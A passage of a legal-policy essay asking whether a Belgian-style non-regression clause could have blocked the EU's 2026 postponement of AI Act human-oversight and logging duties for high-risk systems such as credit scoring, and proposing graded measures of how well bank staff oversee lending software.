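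Backsliding is also hard to prove without measurements. The Brussels court had years of pollution data, and the Weser judgment rests on a scale with five classes for each element. If a law makes it slightly harder to appeal against a decision, there may be no comparable measurement.

Most of these rules would not have stopped the drift at NASA, because they apply to written law, and NASA never repealed its ban on debris. The EU–UK agreement partly addresses this by counting a failure to enforce the law as weakening it. The water rule goes further because it depends on the measured condition of the river.

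### The postponed oversight duties

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI. The rules were due to apply to software such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amendment took effect on 27 July. It delayed the rules for such software by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028.

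None of the rules in the table clearly prevents this. Belgium's constitution binds Belgian legislators, and *Repubblika* concerns the rule of law in member countries. But we can ask what would have happened if the EU had been bound by a clause like Belgium's.

A court would first have to decide whether people had lost anything. The EU could argue that the duties had never applied, so nobody was worse off on 3 August than on 1 August. The Brussels judgment doesn't settle this, because the limits on cars had already taken effect when the parliament suspended them. According to PwC Legal's *No U-turn on LEZ* (2025), the Court's earlier decision to suspend the delay took the most recently adopted rule as the baseline, whether or not anyone had implemented it. The final judgment is narrower, because it relies on the finding that the limits were legally in force.

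The Council of State, which gives non-binding advice on Belgian legislation, took the broader view. It argued that postponing limits that do not yet apply can also reduce protection, because the schedule for tightening them is already part of the law. It has also criticised a decision in Flanders not to tighten limits in Antwerp and Ghent, according to The Brussels Times' *Council of State criticizes decision not to tighten LEZ zone*. The broader view seems better suited to rules that governments introduce in stages, because otherwise governments could promise strict duties and cancel them the week before they start.

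If the court accepted the broader view, it would have to judge whether the loss was significant. Sixteen months is shorter than the two years in Brussels, and people keep their right under data protection law to contest some fully automated decisions. Nobody has figures like those on soot to show how many wrong refusals of credit the new oversight would have prevented.

The delay may have lasting effects, however. The AI Act generally exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If that exemption moves with the new date, a bank that introduces lending software in October 2027 might never have to meet the oversight requirements that would have applied under the original date.

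The EU also had a better reason than Brussels did. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it explained that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Without them, companies might have spent a lot of money on measures that later turned out to be wrong. But this reason doesn't apply equally to every duty. A bank can give an employee the authority to overrule its software without waiting for a European standard, though she will use that authority better if the provider has designed the software to explain its results. A court that followed the Brussels judgment might ask why the EU did not limit the delay to the duties that depended on the standards.

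If such a clause had stopped the delay, it would have protected a legal duty to make oversight possible, but it would not have guaranteed that oversight worked. Even under an unchanged law, the bank in the earlier example could halve the time its officers have for each file and still comply, though they would then miss more mistakes.

A clause modelled on the water rules would cover this. A regulator could sort banks into classes by how many planted mistakes their officers catch, how often customers get wrong decisions corrected, and whether the bank can still assess a mortgage without software. A fall of one class in any of these would count as deterioration, even if the others improved. In the worst class, where a bank has no lower class to fall to, any further decline would count.

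The regulator would need to know each bank's class before it could show that the class had fallen. The AI Act would have helped a little, because it also requires high-risk systems to log their operation automatically. The EU postponed that requirement along with the rest, so companies can run these systems without keeping such logs for another sixteen months.
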